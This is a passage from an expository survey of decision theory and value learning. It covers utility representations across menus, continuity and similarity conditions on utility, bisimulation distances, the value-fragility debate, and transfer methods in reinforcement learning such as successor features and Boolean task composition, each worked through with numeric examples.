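Both approaches aim for a single utility function over everything the agent can describe. Pivato (2025) gives up that aim in a draft paper, *Global subjective expected utility representations*. In his framework, an agent faces many menus of possible outcomes and many sources of uncertainty, such as horse races and the weather. She has a utility function for each menu and probabilities for each source. Utility functions for related menus must agree, as must probabilities for related sources.

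A choice in this theory is an act, which assigns an outcome to each way the uncertainty could turn out. Relations between menus are maps. A map may place a small menu inside a larger one, express an analogy between two menus, or rearrange the outcomes of one menu, like the swap of two children. Suppose g maps menu X into menu Y, and write g(α) for the act that replaces each outcome x of α with g(x). The compatibility condition is that, for all acts α and β with outcomes in X,

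α is at least as good as β exactly when g(α) is at least as good as g(β).

This is invariance again, except that g can now map one set of outcomes, X, to another, Y. The utilities must therefore satisfy a similar equation, u_Y(g(x)) = K·u_X(x) + L, with K positive.

A similar condition applies to beliefs. When acts depend only on whether it rains, the agent must rank them the same way whether or not she also considers the wind. Her probability of rain must equal the sum of her probabilities for rain with wind and rain without it. The condition also applies across levels of awareness, because someone who has never thought of the wind has a coarser list of possibilities. It also covers symmetry among possibilities, so if no rearrangement of the colours in an urn changes an agent's preferences, she must consider all the colours equally probable.

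Pivato proves that such a family of beliefs and utilities exists if her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- independence, for random mixtures of acts;
- continuity, for the same mixtures;
- dominance, so that an act is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good however the uncertainty turns out;
- boundedness, so that every menu has a best and a worst outcome.

The theorem also requires that, for every outcome, there is an act that gives it whatever happens. Chains of maps must connect all the sources of uncertainty, and, roughly, any two menus must have links to some third menu. Without the last requirement, an agent could use one set of probabilities when the prizes are money and another when they are holidays, as long as the two sets agree on the few acts that the menus share. When all the conditions hold, the agent's probabilities are unique. We can still choose the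 zero and unit of utility separately for each menu, if we adjust K and L to match. A more abstract version of the theorem covers agents who can't list the possible states or outcomes.

### The review months

In Pivato's main example, an employee will soon move to one of three divisions. Division 1 holds staff reviews from January to June, Division 2 from May to October, and Division 3 from September to February. In each division she can choose the month of her review, and she always wants the latest one. Pivato gives her the following utilities.

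| Division | Months, from worst to best | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, February, March, April, May, June | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | May, June, July, August, September, October | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | September, October, November, December, January, February | 1 to 6 |

Any two of these menus have two months in common, and she ranks those months the same way in both. For example, May and June have utilities of 5 and 6 in Division 1, and of 1 and 2 in Division 2. Each month's utility is 4 lower in Division 2, but the constant L in the equation allows for that difference.

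Yet no ranking of all twelve months agrees with all three menus. She prefers June to January in Division 1, October to June in Division 2, and January to October in Division 3, which makes a cycle. For the same reason, the utilities can't be put on one scale. If January to June are worth 1 to 6, then May to October must be worth 5 to 10 and September to February 9 to 14, so January would be worth both 1 and 13.

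The example does not meet the theorem's condition on links between menus if the only maps are those that place each shared pair of months inside the larger menus. Pivato shows that it meets the condition once we add the analogy between the divisions, which shifts every month four months later. But the table gives a suitable family of utilities even without the analogy, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

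It is less clear whether the employee is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists agree with Jeffrey that a rational agent may leave some options unranked, but only if her ranking could be completed without breaking rules such as transitivity. The employee's ranking of months cannot be completed in this way. Pivato replies that the employee will never have to choose from all twelve months, so it is unclear why she needs a ranking of them.

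A defender of the usual theory can answer that the months are not complete outcomes, because January in Division 1 is the earliest month she could have and January in Division 3 is almost the latest. Including the division in each outcome gives eighteen outcomes and no cycle. But the menus no longer overlap, so nothing requires her to rank May and June the same way in Divisions 1 and 2. We would have to add that requirement separately, whereas Pivato's maps already include it.

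Jeffrey's theory would give her an overall ranking of months, though she might not be able to use it. Suppose the utilities in the table are comparable across divisions, and that if her review is in February, she is equally likely to be in Division 1 or Division 3. "My review is in February" is then worth (2 + 6)/2 = 4. "My review is in March" is worth 3, since only Division 1 holds reviews in March. February is therefore better news than March, even though she would choose March in Division 1, the only division that offers both.

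Pivato gives a similar example about beliefs. A doctor sees patients with diseases in two of three organ systems, and each system can have one of two diseases, type 0 or type 1. For each pair of systems, she believes that each type is equally probable in either system and that the two types differ with probability 0.8. Her beliefs about different pairs agree about each single system, but no probability distribution over all three systems fits them. With only two types, at most two of the three pairs can differ, so the probabilities that each pair differs can't add up to more than 2, but hers add up to 2.4.

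The doctor never faces this conflict because disease in all three systems is immediately fatal, so she never sees such a patient. A fuller description would also remove the conflict, as with the months. A patient with diseases in the first two systems differs from one with diseases in the last two, so a single probability function can cover all the patients if it also includes which systems are affected.

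## How can similar outcomes be given similar values?

A salary of $50,000 is almost the same as one of $50,001, but the VNM axioms allow any gap in utility between them. Despite its name, the continuity axiom doesn't prevent this, because it concerns small changes in probability, not in the prizes.

Suppose a woman's utility equals her salary in thousands of dollars, plus 10 if she earns at least $50,000, because that is what her brother earns. She satisfies all four axioms. Her ranking of certain salaries is also continuous, since she always prefers more money. The jump affects her choices only when they involve lotteries. An even chance of $40,000 or $60,000 has an expected utility of (40 + 70)/2 = 55. She prefers this lottery to a certain $49,999, which has a utility of 49.999, but one more dollar of certain salary reverses her preference, because $50,000 has a utility of 60.

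### Continuity in outcomes

In 1972, the economist Jean-Michel Grandmont found a condition that rules out such jumps. If one sequence of lotteries approaches a lottery L, another approaches a lottery M, and every lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then L must be at least as good as M. A sequence approaches L when, for every bounded continuous function of the prizes, the function's average under the lotteries in the sequence approaches its average under L. Lotteries can therefore approach L through changes in their prizes or their probabilities.

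The woman violates this condition. She prefers the gamble to each of the salaries $49,999, $49,999.90, $49,999.99 and so on, which approach $50,000. The condition therefore requires her to consider the gamble at least as good as $50,000, but she thinks it is worse.

Grandmont's theorem applies when some countable set of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to all the others. An agent with complete and transitive preferences then satisfies independence and the new condition if and only if she has a VNM utility that is continuous and bounded (it has an upper and a lower limit). Hosoya gives a short proof. Continuity follows much as in the salary example, but it is less obvious why utility must be bounded.

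Suppose getting nothing has a utility of 0, an apple has a utility of 1, and utility has no upper limit. Then for every n, there is a prize with a utility above 2ⁿ. A lottery that gives this prize with probability 1/2ⁿ, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility above 1, so it is better than an apple. But as n grows, the chance of winning shrinks towards zero, so these lotteries approach the certainty of getting nothing. By Grandmont's condition, getting nothing would then have to be at least as good as an apple, which contradicts the apple's higher utility.

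The condition therefore excludes √x and ln x as utilities for unlimited sums of money, along with any sum of values that can grow without limit. Hosoya considers it too strong for standard applications and proposes a weaker one. We cover the outcomes with a series of growing regions, such as $0 to $1,000 and $0 to $2,000, and apply Grandmont's condition only to lotteries whose prizes all lie in the same region. The proof that utility must be bounded no longer works, because it uses ever larger prizes that don't all fit in any one region. For lotteries with finitely many prizes, Hosoya proves that independence and the weaker condition hold if and only if the agent has a continuous VNM utility, bounded or not. The result does not extend to all lotteries, because an unbounded utility may have no expected value when prizes can be arbitrarily large.

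Even so, a continuous utility function can give very different values to similar outcomes. If the woman's extra 10 units built up smoothly between $49,999 and $50,000, her utility would be continuous, but that dollar would still matter enormously to her. When outcomes are separate from each other, every utility function is continuous. No sequence of other whole numbers gets arbitrarily close to two, for example, so the agent who assigned 7, −3, 7.2 and 0 to one, two, three and four apples has a continuous utility function.

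### Limits on the rate of change

A stronger requirement limits how fast utility can change. Let d(x, y) be the distance between outcomes x and y, and let L be the limit. Then

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

A Lipschitz condition keeps the values of similar outcomes close by limiting the difference between them to at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the outcomes. If the multiple is 2, u(x) = 3 and the distance from x to y is 0.5, then u(y) can differ from 3 by at most 1, so it lies between 2 and 4. Other outcomes with known values can narrow this range. If u(z) = 5 and the distance from z to y is 0.75, u(y) must also lie between 3.5 and 6.5, which leaves 3.5 to 4.

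The unit of VNM utility is arbitrary, so a limit of 2 has no meaning until we choose one. Let the worst outcome have a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. We can then state the condition as an axiom about gambles, using a ticket that gives the best outcome with probability L × d(x, y) and the worst outcome otherwise. The agent must find a 50/50 gamble between y and the ticket at least as good as a 50/50 gamble between x and the worst outcome. This means the ticket must make up for getting y instead of x.

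On this scale, the agent with the strange taste in apples has utilities of 0.98, 0, 1 and 0.29. A limit of 0.5 per apple rules her out, because her utilities for one and two apples differ by 0.98. No two utilities on the scale differ by more than 1, so a limit of 1 per apple rules out nobody. How much the axiom rules out therefore depends on the number we choose for L, and we need some reason for choosing it.

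Some reasonable utility functions have no such limit. With square-root utility, going from nothing to one cent raises utility by 0.1, a rate of 10 per dollar. Going from nothing to a hundredth of a cent raises it by 0.01, a rate of 100 per dollar, and the rate grows without limit as the gain shrinks.

A limit on how fast utility can change between outcomes lets us estimate many utilities from a few questions if outcomes differ in only a few ways. If salaries run from 0 to 1 on some scale and the limit is 2, then 11 questions, about salaries of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, give every other utility to within 0.1. If outcomes have ten attributes, and the distance between two outcomes is their largest difference in any attribute, the same spacing requires 11¹⁰ questions, or about 26 billion.

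### Characteristics

We can ask fewer questions if only some features of an outcome matter. In 1966, the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods for their characteristics, such as the nutrients in food. Different goods can share a characteristic, and a combination of goods can have characteristics that none of them has alone. He complained that consumer theory ignored these characteristics, so it could not explain why two models of car are closer substitutes than a car and a loaf of bread.

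The axiom is that outcomes with the same characteristics are equally good. Utility then has the form u(x) = F(c(x)), where c(x) lists the characteristics of x. To predict the value of a new good, we also need to know something about F. Suppose a shopper values a fruit at a weighted sum of its sweetness and juiciness. An apple has 3 units of sweetness and 1 of juiciness, and is worth 7 to her. A pear has 2 of each and is worth 6. The weights must then be 2 for sweetness and 1 for juiciness. A mandarin, which she has never tried, has 2 units of sweetness and 4 of juiciness, so it should be worth 8 to her.

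Under the axiom, she cannot care which of two identical things she has. A widow who would not exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy violates it, unless we include the ring's history among its characteristics. As with additivity, we can answer any counterexample by adding characteristics, but once they distinguish every outcome from every other, any utility function satisfies the axiom.

### Correlated values

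A rate limit gives a range for an unknown utility but doesn't indicate which values in it are likely. A kernel does, because it specifies in advance how strongly the utilities of any two outcomes are correlated. The computer scientists Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced this method for learning preferences in 2005, using a Gaussian process, which is a kind of probability distribution over functions. Their method learns from comparisons between pairs of options and allows for occasional mistakes in the answers.

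The calculation is easier to follow when we know some utilities exactly. Before asking a client anything, a careers adviser treats the client's utility for each job as normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She thinks the utilities of a job in Leeds and a similar job in York have a correlation of 0.8. If she learns that the Leeds job has a utility of 2, her estimate for the York job becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the correlation were only 0.1, her estimate would be 0.2 and she would be almost as uncertain as before.

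Now she learns that a job in Hull has a utility of 0.5. Its correlation is 0.8 with York and 0.5 with Leeds. Because Leeds and Hull are correlated, they partly repeat the same information, so each gets a weight of 0.8/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.53. Her estimate for York falls to 0.53 × (2 + 0.5) = 1.33, and the standard deviation falls to 0.38.

Analysts usually calculate the correlations from the distance between outcomes. One common formula is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance and ℓ determines how far apart two outcomes can be and still have similar values. Outcomes that are ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and those 3ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.01. Kernels can also represent relations other than distance. If a voter is delighted when one candidate wins an election, she will probably be unhappy when the rival wins, so the adviser could give the two results a correlation of −0.8.

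Unlike the earlier conditions, a kernel describes what the adviser expects and doesn't rule out any utilities the client might have. The client could still have utilities of 2 for Leeds and −2 for York. With a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.63, so a difference of 4 would be more than six standard deviations from what the adviser expected. She would need strong evidence to believe it, but enough clear answers from the client could persuade her.

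### States that lead to similar futures

In reinforcement learning, we can calculate a suitable distance from a model of the environment. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup proposed a distance in 2004 that counts two states as near if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. It builds on bisimulation, a relation that computer scientists use to identify systems that behave in the same way. In one version,

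d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ·W(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ),

where r is the reward, γ is a discount below 1, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over the next state after action a. W is the cheapest way to turn one of these distributions into the other, if moving probability from one state to another costs the amount moved times the distance between them.

The distance appears on both sides of the equation, so we can find it step by step. We start by setting all distances to 0, put them into the right-hand side, and repeat with the results. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to the solution.

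On a two-day trip, a traveller can visit either a museum, worth 1, and then a beach, worth 4, or a castle, worth 1.5, and then a market, worth 3. She has no other choices to make, and she discounts the second day by a factor of 0.9. The beach and the market are a distance of 1 apart, so the museum and the castle are 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 apart. If the castle led to the beach or the market with equal probability, only half the probability would have to move from the market to the beach to match the museum, and the museum and the castle would be 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 apart.

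Two states can never differ in value by more than this distance:

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V is the expected total discounted reward under the best choice of actions. This is a rate limit with L = 1, but here it is a theorem instead of an assumption. If we take the same action in both states, the immediate rewards differ by at most the first term in the recursion. If the values of later states differ by no more than the distances between them, the expected value of the future differs by at most the second term. In the example, the museum has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the castle, when it leads to the market, has a value of 1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.2. The difference is 0.4, well within the limit of 1.4, because the castle's better first day partly makes up for its worse second one.

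Two states can be equally good and still be far apart. Suppose a prize of 10 is behind the left door in one room and behind the right door in another. Both rooms are worth 10, but the distance between them is also 10, because opening the same door yields 10 in one room and nothing in the other.

This distance is 0 between two hotel rooms that differ only in their wallpaper, if the wallpaper doesn't affect rewards, now or later. But to calculate the distance, we have to know every reward and every transition probability, and anyone who knows those could calculate the values directly.

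### Similar problems instead of similar outcomes

The case-based decision theory that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995 also relies on similarity, but between decision problems. The agent remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem, the act she chose and the result. When she faces a new problem p, she gives each act a the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q)·u(r),

where the sum covers the cases in which she chose a, q is the problem she faced then, s(p, q) is its similarity to p, and r is the result.

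A visitor to a new town is deciding where to eat. She remembers two Thai dinners, one worth 5 in a town with a similarity of 0.9 to this one, and another worth −4 in a town with a similarity of 0.2. She multiplies each dinner's value by the town's similarity and adds the results, so Thai food scores 4.5 − 0.8 = 3.7. Her one Italian dinner was worth 6 in a town with a similarity of 0.5, so Italian food scores 3, and she chooses Thai.

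The visitor doesn't need any probabilities. Because the theory takes u as given, she could have a utility of 5 for one curry and −4 for a nearly identical one. Unlike in VNM theory, the zero of utility matters. Subtracting 3 from every utility wouldn't change a VNM agent's choices, but it would change the visitor's, because her scores would become 0.4 for Thai food and 1.5 for Italian. An act she has never tried scores 0, so zero is the level at which she is satisfied enough not to try something new.

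### Close in description, far apart in value

People often describe outcomes in terms that have little to do with their value. LessWrong's *Complexity of Value* points out that dialing nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. If talking to the friend is worth 10 and talking to a stranger is worth 0, any limit on how much changing one digit can change the value must be at least 10, which is too loose to exclude anything of interest. A kernel based on the number of matching digits would do worse, because it would give a confident prediction that calling the wrong number is almost as good as calling the right one.

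In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related claim about whole systems of values. He accepts that people could lose some of their values without disaster, but thinks that losing any one of several others would make the future almost worthless. For example, a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, might spend the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. Another mind might want the feelings that people enjoy, such as the feeling of having made a discovery, without caring whether it had discovered anything.

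Here two utility functions are close together but favour outcomes that are far apart. This can't happen if the functions give similar numbers to every outcome. If they never differ by more than ε, choosing by the wrong one loses at most 2ε of utility, because its number can be up to ε too high for the outcome we choose and up to ε too low for the best one. So the danger comes from omissions that look small in a description of someone's values but make a big difference to the utilities of some outcomes.

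For example, let the value of a hundred days be their average quality times the number of different experiences they contain. A hundred different days with an average quality of 9 are then worth 9 × 100 = 900. Repeating the best day, which has a quality of 10, a hundred times is worth only 10 × 1 = 10. Someone who looked only at average quality would choose the repetition, since 10 is more than 9, and get a value of 10 instead of 900. But if every option contained a hundred different days, ignoring variety would not change the ranking.

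How fragile values are in practice therefore depends on the options and on how hard someone searches for the best one. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a discussion of the essay, one commenter agrees that relentlessly optimising a slightly wrong function would probably give a dull universe, but argues that only an agent with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else could bring this about. Another objects that Yudkowsky's claim about probability is undefined until he specifies how to sample from the possible utility functions. Yudkowsky offers examples more than arguments, and writes that the full defence depends on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

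### Measuring distance by what matters

One response to the telephone example is to measure the distance between outcomes by the features that matter, not by digits. But this could make the condition empty. If we define d(x, y) as |u(x) − u(y)|, every utility function satisfies a rate limit of 1, including that of the agent with the strange taste in apples.

Hosoya sees a subtler version of this problem in a 2014 paper by David Dillenberger and Vijay Krishna. They allow unbounded utility by changing what it means for lotteries to be close, using a function g that limits how fast utility can grow. For any continuous utility function, we can construct a g that makes the agent's preferences continuous in the new sense, at least over lotteries for which g has a finite average. But this g depends on the agent's utility, so what counts as close depends on the preferences we wanted to test. Hosoya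 finds this "a little odd" and thinks it makes the approach hard to use as an axiom without further assumptions.

The definition of closeness doesn't have to be circular, though. We could say that two telephone numbers are close if the same person, or a similar person, answers. Two numbers for the same house are then close even if they have no digits in common. We can find out who answers without knowing whom the caller likes. We do need to know that callers care about people and not digits, which might not be true of someone who collects memorable numbers, but this is a much cruder fact than the value of each call. A distance based on it can also turn out to be wrong. It predicts that calls to a pair of twins will have similar values, but a caller might enjoy talking to one twin and dread talking to the other.

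A distance between outcomes can help to predict an agent's preferences if we fix it before we look at the preferences it is meant to predict. We may fit it to some of her choices, as long as we test it on others. Bisimulation distance meets this standard in a different way. The only facts about value it uses are the rewards for single steps, and it limits how much value can differ over a whole future.

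Sudden jumps in value are still a problem. An exam mark of 49 may be nearly the same as a mark of 50, except that 50 is a pass. We can add "passed" to the list of features, but only if we know that the pass mark matters. When an outcome is new, we may not know which of its features matter in this way.

### Predicting values from the values they serve

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the task of predicting someone's values for untested outcomes the value generalization problem. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his past behaviour that he would object to one. Similarity between people and products can solve some problems of this kind. Spotify, for example, predicts whether people will like bands they have never heard. But it needs a lot of data, works badly when values depend on personal circumstances,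 and has nothing to go on when an outcome is unprecedented.

His solution is that people value many things because of their effects on other things they value. He is confident that the cousin of the French president Emmanuel Macron, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values health. The value of an outcome o is then its intrinsic value r(o) plus its impact on each other outcome xᵢ that it affects:

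V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In the simple version, the impact of o on x is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the same expected value if o does not happen. This equals the change o makes to the probability of x, multiplied by the difference in value between x and its absence.

For example, suppose Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Having the flu is worth −50 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her chance of flu from 12% to 4%. The vaccination's impact is 0.08 × 50 = 4. If a sore arm gives it an intrinsic value of −1, its total value is 3. If she were already immune, the impact would be 0 and the total value would be −1.

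A live scorpion and a realistic plastic one look alike but have very different values, because only the live one can sting. If the live scorpion raises the chance of a sting from 0 to 10%, and a sting is worth −40, its presence is worth −4. A child who had never seen a scorpion could predict this difference after learning that scorpions sting.

The formula resembles Jeffrey's, but de Font-Reaulx adds that it should count only what an outcome causes. Otherwise, phoning a doctor would lose value because it is evidence of illness.

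He argues that utility functions hide this structure. They can represent that Miriam values both the vaccine and avoiding the flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it prevents flu. A program that watched her get vaccinated might infer that she enjoys vaccinations, and would then have no reason to predict that she would welcome a pill that prevents flu. Knowing her reason also lets us predict how her preferences would change with her beliefs. If she learned that this year's vaccine doesn't work, she would no longer want it. But this dependence on beliefs raises the question of which preferences to act on when the beliefs are false, as when someone smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

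The proposal reduces the value generalization problem to knowing what the person values for its own sake and what she thinks causes what. De Font-Reaulx rejects the view that human values are irreducibly complex. His examples show that many values depend on others, but not how many basic values remain. LessWrong quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people seem to value for their own sake. It includes health, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty, and ends with "etc." If we left novelty off the list of basic values, the formula would reproduce the mistake about the hundred days.

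The commenters on Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about the same point. One noted that the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions with a function of 8,000 parts. We could throw all of them away and still rebuild a good chess computer, because the parts only served the goal of winning. The commenter thought human values were also details that served some further purpose. Another replied that if Deep Blue had cared about the 8,000 parts for their own sake, losing them would have been a disaster. Both are right about the cases they describe, because we can recover a lost value from a deeper one only if the person held the lost value for the sake of the deeper one.

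### Similarity and the way people divide possibilities

So far, we have assumed that an agent's values are separate from her description of the possibilities. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that for people the two overlap. To plan, a person has to sort endless possibilities into a manageable number of kinds, and she treats everything within a kind as the same. The sorting therefore determines which outcomes count as similar before she compares any values.

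In one of her examples, Hamza wants to buy windows that are safe for birds. He sorts windows into single-pane and double-pane, and buys double-pane because they are slightly safer on average. He knows that a visible coating makes far more difference, but doesn't think of it when planning. To add numbers to her example, suppose the yearly harm to birds is 2 for coated single-pane windows, 1 for coated double-pane, 10 for uncoated single-pane and 9 for uncoated double-pane, with equally many of each on sale. Hamza can then expect a harm of 5 from double-pane windows, compared with 6 from single-pane. If he had sorted windows by coating instead, with the same beliefs and the same concern for birds, he could have bought coated ones and expected a harm of 1.5.

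An engineer could avoid this by using the agent's goals to work out the best way to sort possibilities. A robot that trims hedges in a maze needs to represent their height, while one that only has to find its way out can use a floor plan. We could guess each robot's goal from its map, but the map would only reflect a goal the engineer had already chosen. Aronowitz calls this view "mere reflection" and thinks it is wrong about people, because language, culture and their own past also shape how they sort possibilities. She cites a 2018 experiment in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion.

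Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and this can lead her to choose a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life. On this view, how a person sorts possibilities is part of what she values, so Masha is ambivalent and could resolve the conflict by changing either how she sorts her options or the values that conflict with it.

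The evidence supports the claim that people's categories have sources other than their current goals, but it is less clear that the categories are values. Someone who moves abroad may convert prices into her old currency for years without caring about that currency, and Masha's question about lunch may be a similar habit. Aronowitz's strongest reason for thinking that they are values is that categories can be worth keeping. Another of her characters, Zaid, begins to notice what is good or bad for birds only because he spends time with a brother who loves them. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will agree.

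This matters to anyone who builds a distance or a kernel from the distinctions that people draw. An analyst who studied how Masha plans her meals would place a beef stew far from a cheese pie, and two beef stews close together even if only one was spicy. If her question is only a habit, the predictions would give weight to a rule she has rejected. If Aronowitz is right, they would reflect something about her values that she would deny if asked.

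## How can such structure be built into a learned value function?

In reinforcement learning, a program usually learns its value function from experience. If it learns a separate number for every state in every task, nothing carries over to a new task. An engineer can avoid this by building relations between outcomes into the form of the function before learning begins. For example, the engineer can require the value of a plan to be a weighted sum of what the plan produces, or to stay the same when left and right are swapped.

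### Reusing what a policy produces

Suppose a robot picks fruit in an orchard, and its reward is the price of the fruit. When prices change, its old values are wrong, but its old routes still yield the same fruit. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum

r = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d,

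where the features φ describe what happens in the step, such as the number of apples and pears picked, and the weights w are the prices. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy afterwards. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values,

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a),

where ψᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of feature i. Barreto and colleagues call these totals successor features. They depend on the policy but not on the prices, so the robot can learn them once and multiply them by whatever the new prices are.

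For example, suppose the robot can pick four apples or one pear in the morning, and one apple or three pears in the afternoon. Ignoring discounting, always picking apples yields five apples, and always picking pears yields four pears. If each fruit is worth 1, the apple policy is worth 5 and the pear policy is worth 4. If pears become worth 2 each, the pear policy is worth 8, and the robot can work this out without trying the policy again.

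The robot can also combine its old policies. In each state, it calculates the value of taking each action and then following each old policy, and it takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. When each fruit is worth 1, picking apples in the morning and then following the pear policy yields four apples and three pears, worth 7. No other combination is worth as much, so the robot picks apples in the morning. In the afternoon it picks pears, since three pears are worth more than one apple. Its total of 7 is higher than the total from either old policy.

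If the values are exact, the combined policy is provably at least as good as every old policy in every state, but it may not be the best possible policy. Suppose a tree with ten of each fruit stands two steps away from both old routes. After one step towards it, both old policies would turn back, so the robot's calculation of that step's value doesn't include the tree's fruit.

The formula for Q is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of the features and nothing else about the environment changes. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward meets the first condition if we count the reward itself as a feature, just as we could count "having both shoes" as one of the parts of a bundle. This doesn't help with new tasks, because a new bonus for delivering both kinds of fruit together, for example, would need a feature that the robot had not tracked.

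A second theorem says how much the robot can lose on a new task compared with the best policy for it. With exact values, the loss is at most

2 × φ_max × D/(1 − γ),

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature list in any step, D is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the robot has learned an optimal policy, and γ is the discount. If φ_max is 1, γ is 0.9 and D is 0.1, the loss is at most 2. If the new weights have length 1, values can run from −10 to 10, so this is a useful limit. It resembles the Lipschitz condition on similar outcomes, except that the distance is now between tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features.

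Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a program that moved through four rooms and collected objects of three kinds. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The program's average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies. That method's return was about twice that of Q-learning, a standard algorithm. A version that learned its own features from the first 20 tasks also did well.

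In a second test, a simulated robot arm practised reaching for four targets and got better at reaching for eight others that it had never practised. The engineers had made this easier by using the distances to all twelve targets as its features, so the features already covered what future tasks might reward.

### Tasks joined by "or", "and" and "not"

Some instructions combine tasks with "and", "or" and "not". In *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) consider tasks in which an agent must reach one of several goals, such as rooms in a building. The tasks differ only in which goals earn a high reward. The task "top or left" gives each room the higher of its rewards under "top" and "left", and "top and left" gives it the lower. "Not top" swaps the high and low rewards.

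We can't always combine the values of tasks in the same way. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 for each step, receives 2 for stopping in a room it was told to reach, and loses 0.1 for stopping in any other. It is 3 steps from the top-right room, 4 from the bottom-left and 10 from the top-left. The task "top" is then worth 1.7, because the robot can stop in the top-right room, and "left" is worth 1.6, because it can stop in the bottom-left. The lower value is 1.6, but "top and left" is worth only 1, because the robot has to walk ten steps to the top-left room. We can't work that out from 1.7 and 1.6, since both come from stopping in other rooms.

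Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn an extended value function, which gives a separate value for each goal it might head for. During learning, the agent receives a large penalty for stopping at a different goal, which ensures that each value corresponds to its own goal. The following table shows these values for the robot.

| Room | Top | Left | Top or left | Top and left |
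|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Top-right | 1.7 | −0.4 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Bottom-left | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Bottom-right | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

The third column is the maximum of the first two, and the fourth is the minimum. The robot heads for the room with the highest number in the column, and for "top and left" that room is now the correct one. To get the values for "not top", the robot adds the values it would have if every room were desired to the values it would have if none were, then subtracts the values for "top".

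These rules are exact because the best route to a given room is the same in every task. Changing the task changes only the reward at the end, so the maximum of two tasks' values for a room is the reward along the route plus the larger of the two final rewards. The map from tasks to extended value functions is therefore a homomorphism, as expected utility is for mixing. The proof requires actions to be deterministic and the tasks to have the same rewards everywhere except at the goals. For the tasks to obey all the laws of Boolean logic, the reward at each goal must also be one of only two amounts.

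In the four-room building, an agent that had learned only "top" and "left" could solve all 16 tasks that logic can build from them. In a version with 40 goals, the agent had to learn 7 tasks; with an earlier method that allowed only "or", it had to learn 40. Each extended value function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one. In a video game seen as images, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, with no further training.

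The algebra needs even less learning. In the example, the top-left room is worth 1 if the robot should go there and −1.1 if it shouldn't, whatever the rest of the task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that two extended value functions are therefore always enough, one in which every goal is desired and one in which none is. To solve a new task, the agent uses the logic to work out which goals are desired, then looks up each goal's values in the matching function.

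In buildings with 4, 8 and 16 goals, looking up values earned more reward for the same amount of training per value function, although both methods eventually found the best policy. In the video game, the original method needed less training per function but more in total, because it had more functions to learn.

Neither method is exact when actions have random results. Suppose each of two towns is worth 2 to a traveller. A taxi to either town costs 1, and a shuttle costs 0.1 but goes to one of them at random. The extended values for each town penalise the shuttle, since it might go to the other one. The highest extended value is therefore the taxi's, 2 − 1 = 1, so she takes a taxi, although the shuttle is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.

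Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that their composed policies stayed optimal or nearly optimal when they relaxed their assumptions, including the assumption that each action has a certain result. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that with n goals, each of the 2ⁿ − 1 sets of desired goals can require a different action, as the three sets do for the traveller. They also made their robot slip on up to half of its moves. As slips became more common, both methods' returns fell below the best possible, and the original method's return fell faster in the largest building.

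### When the agent doesn't choose

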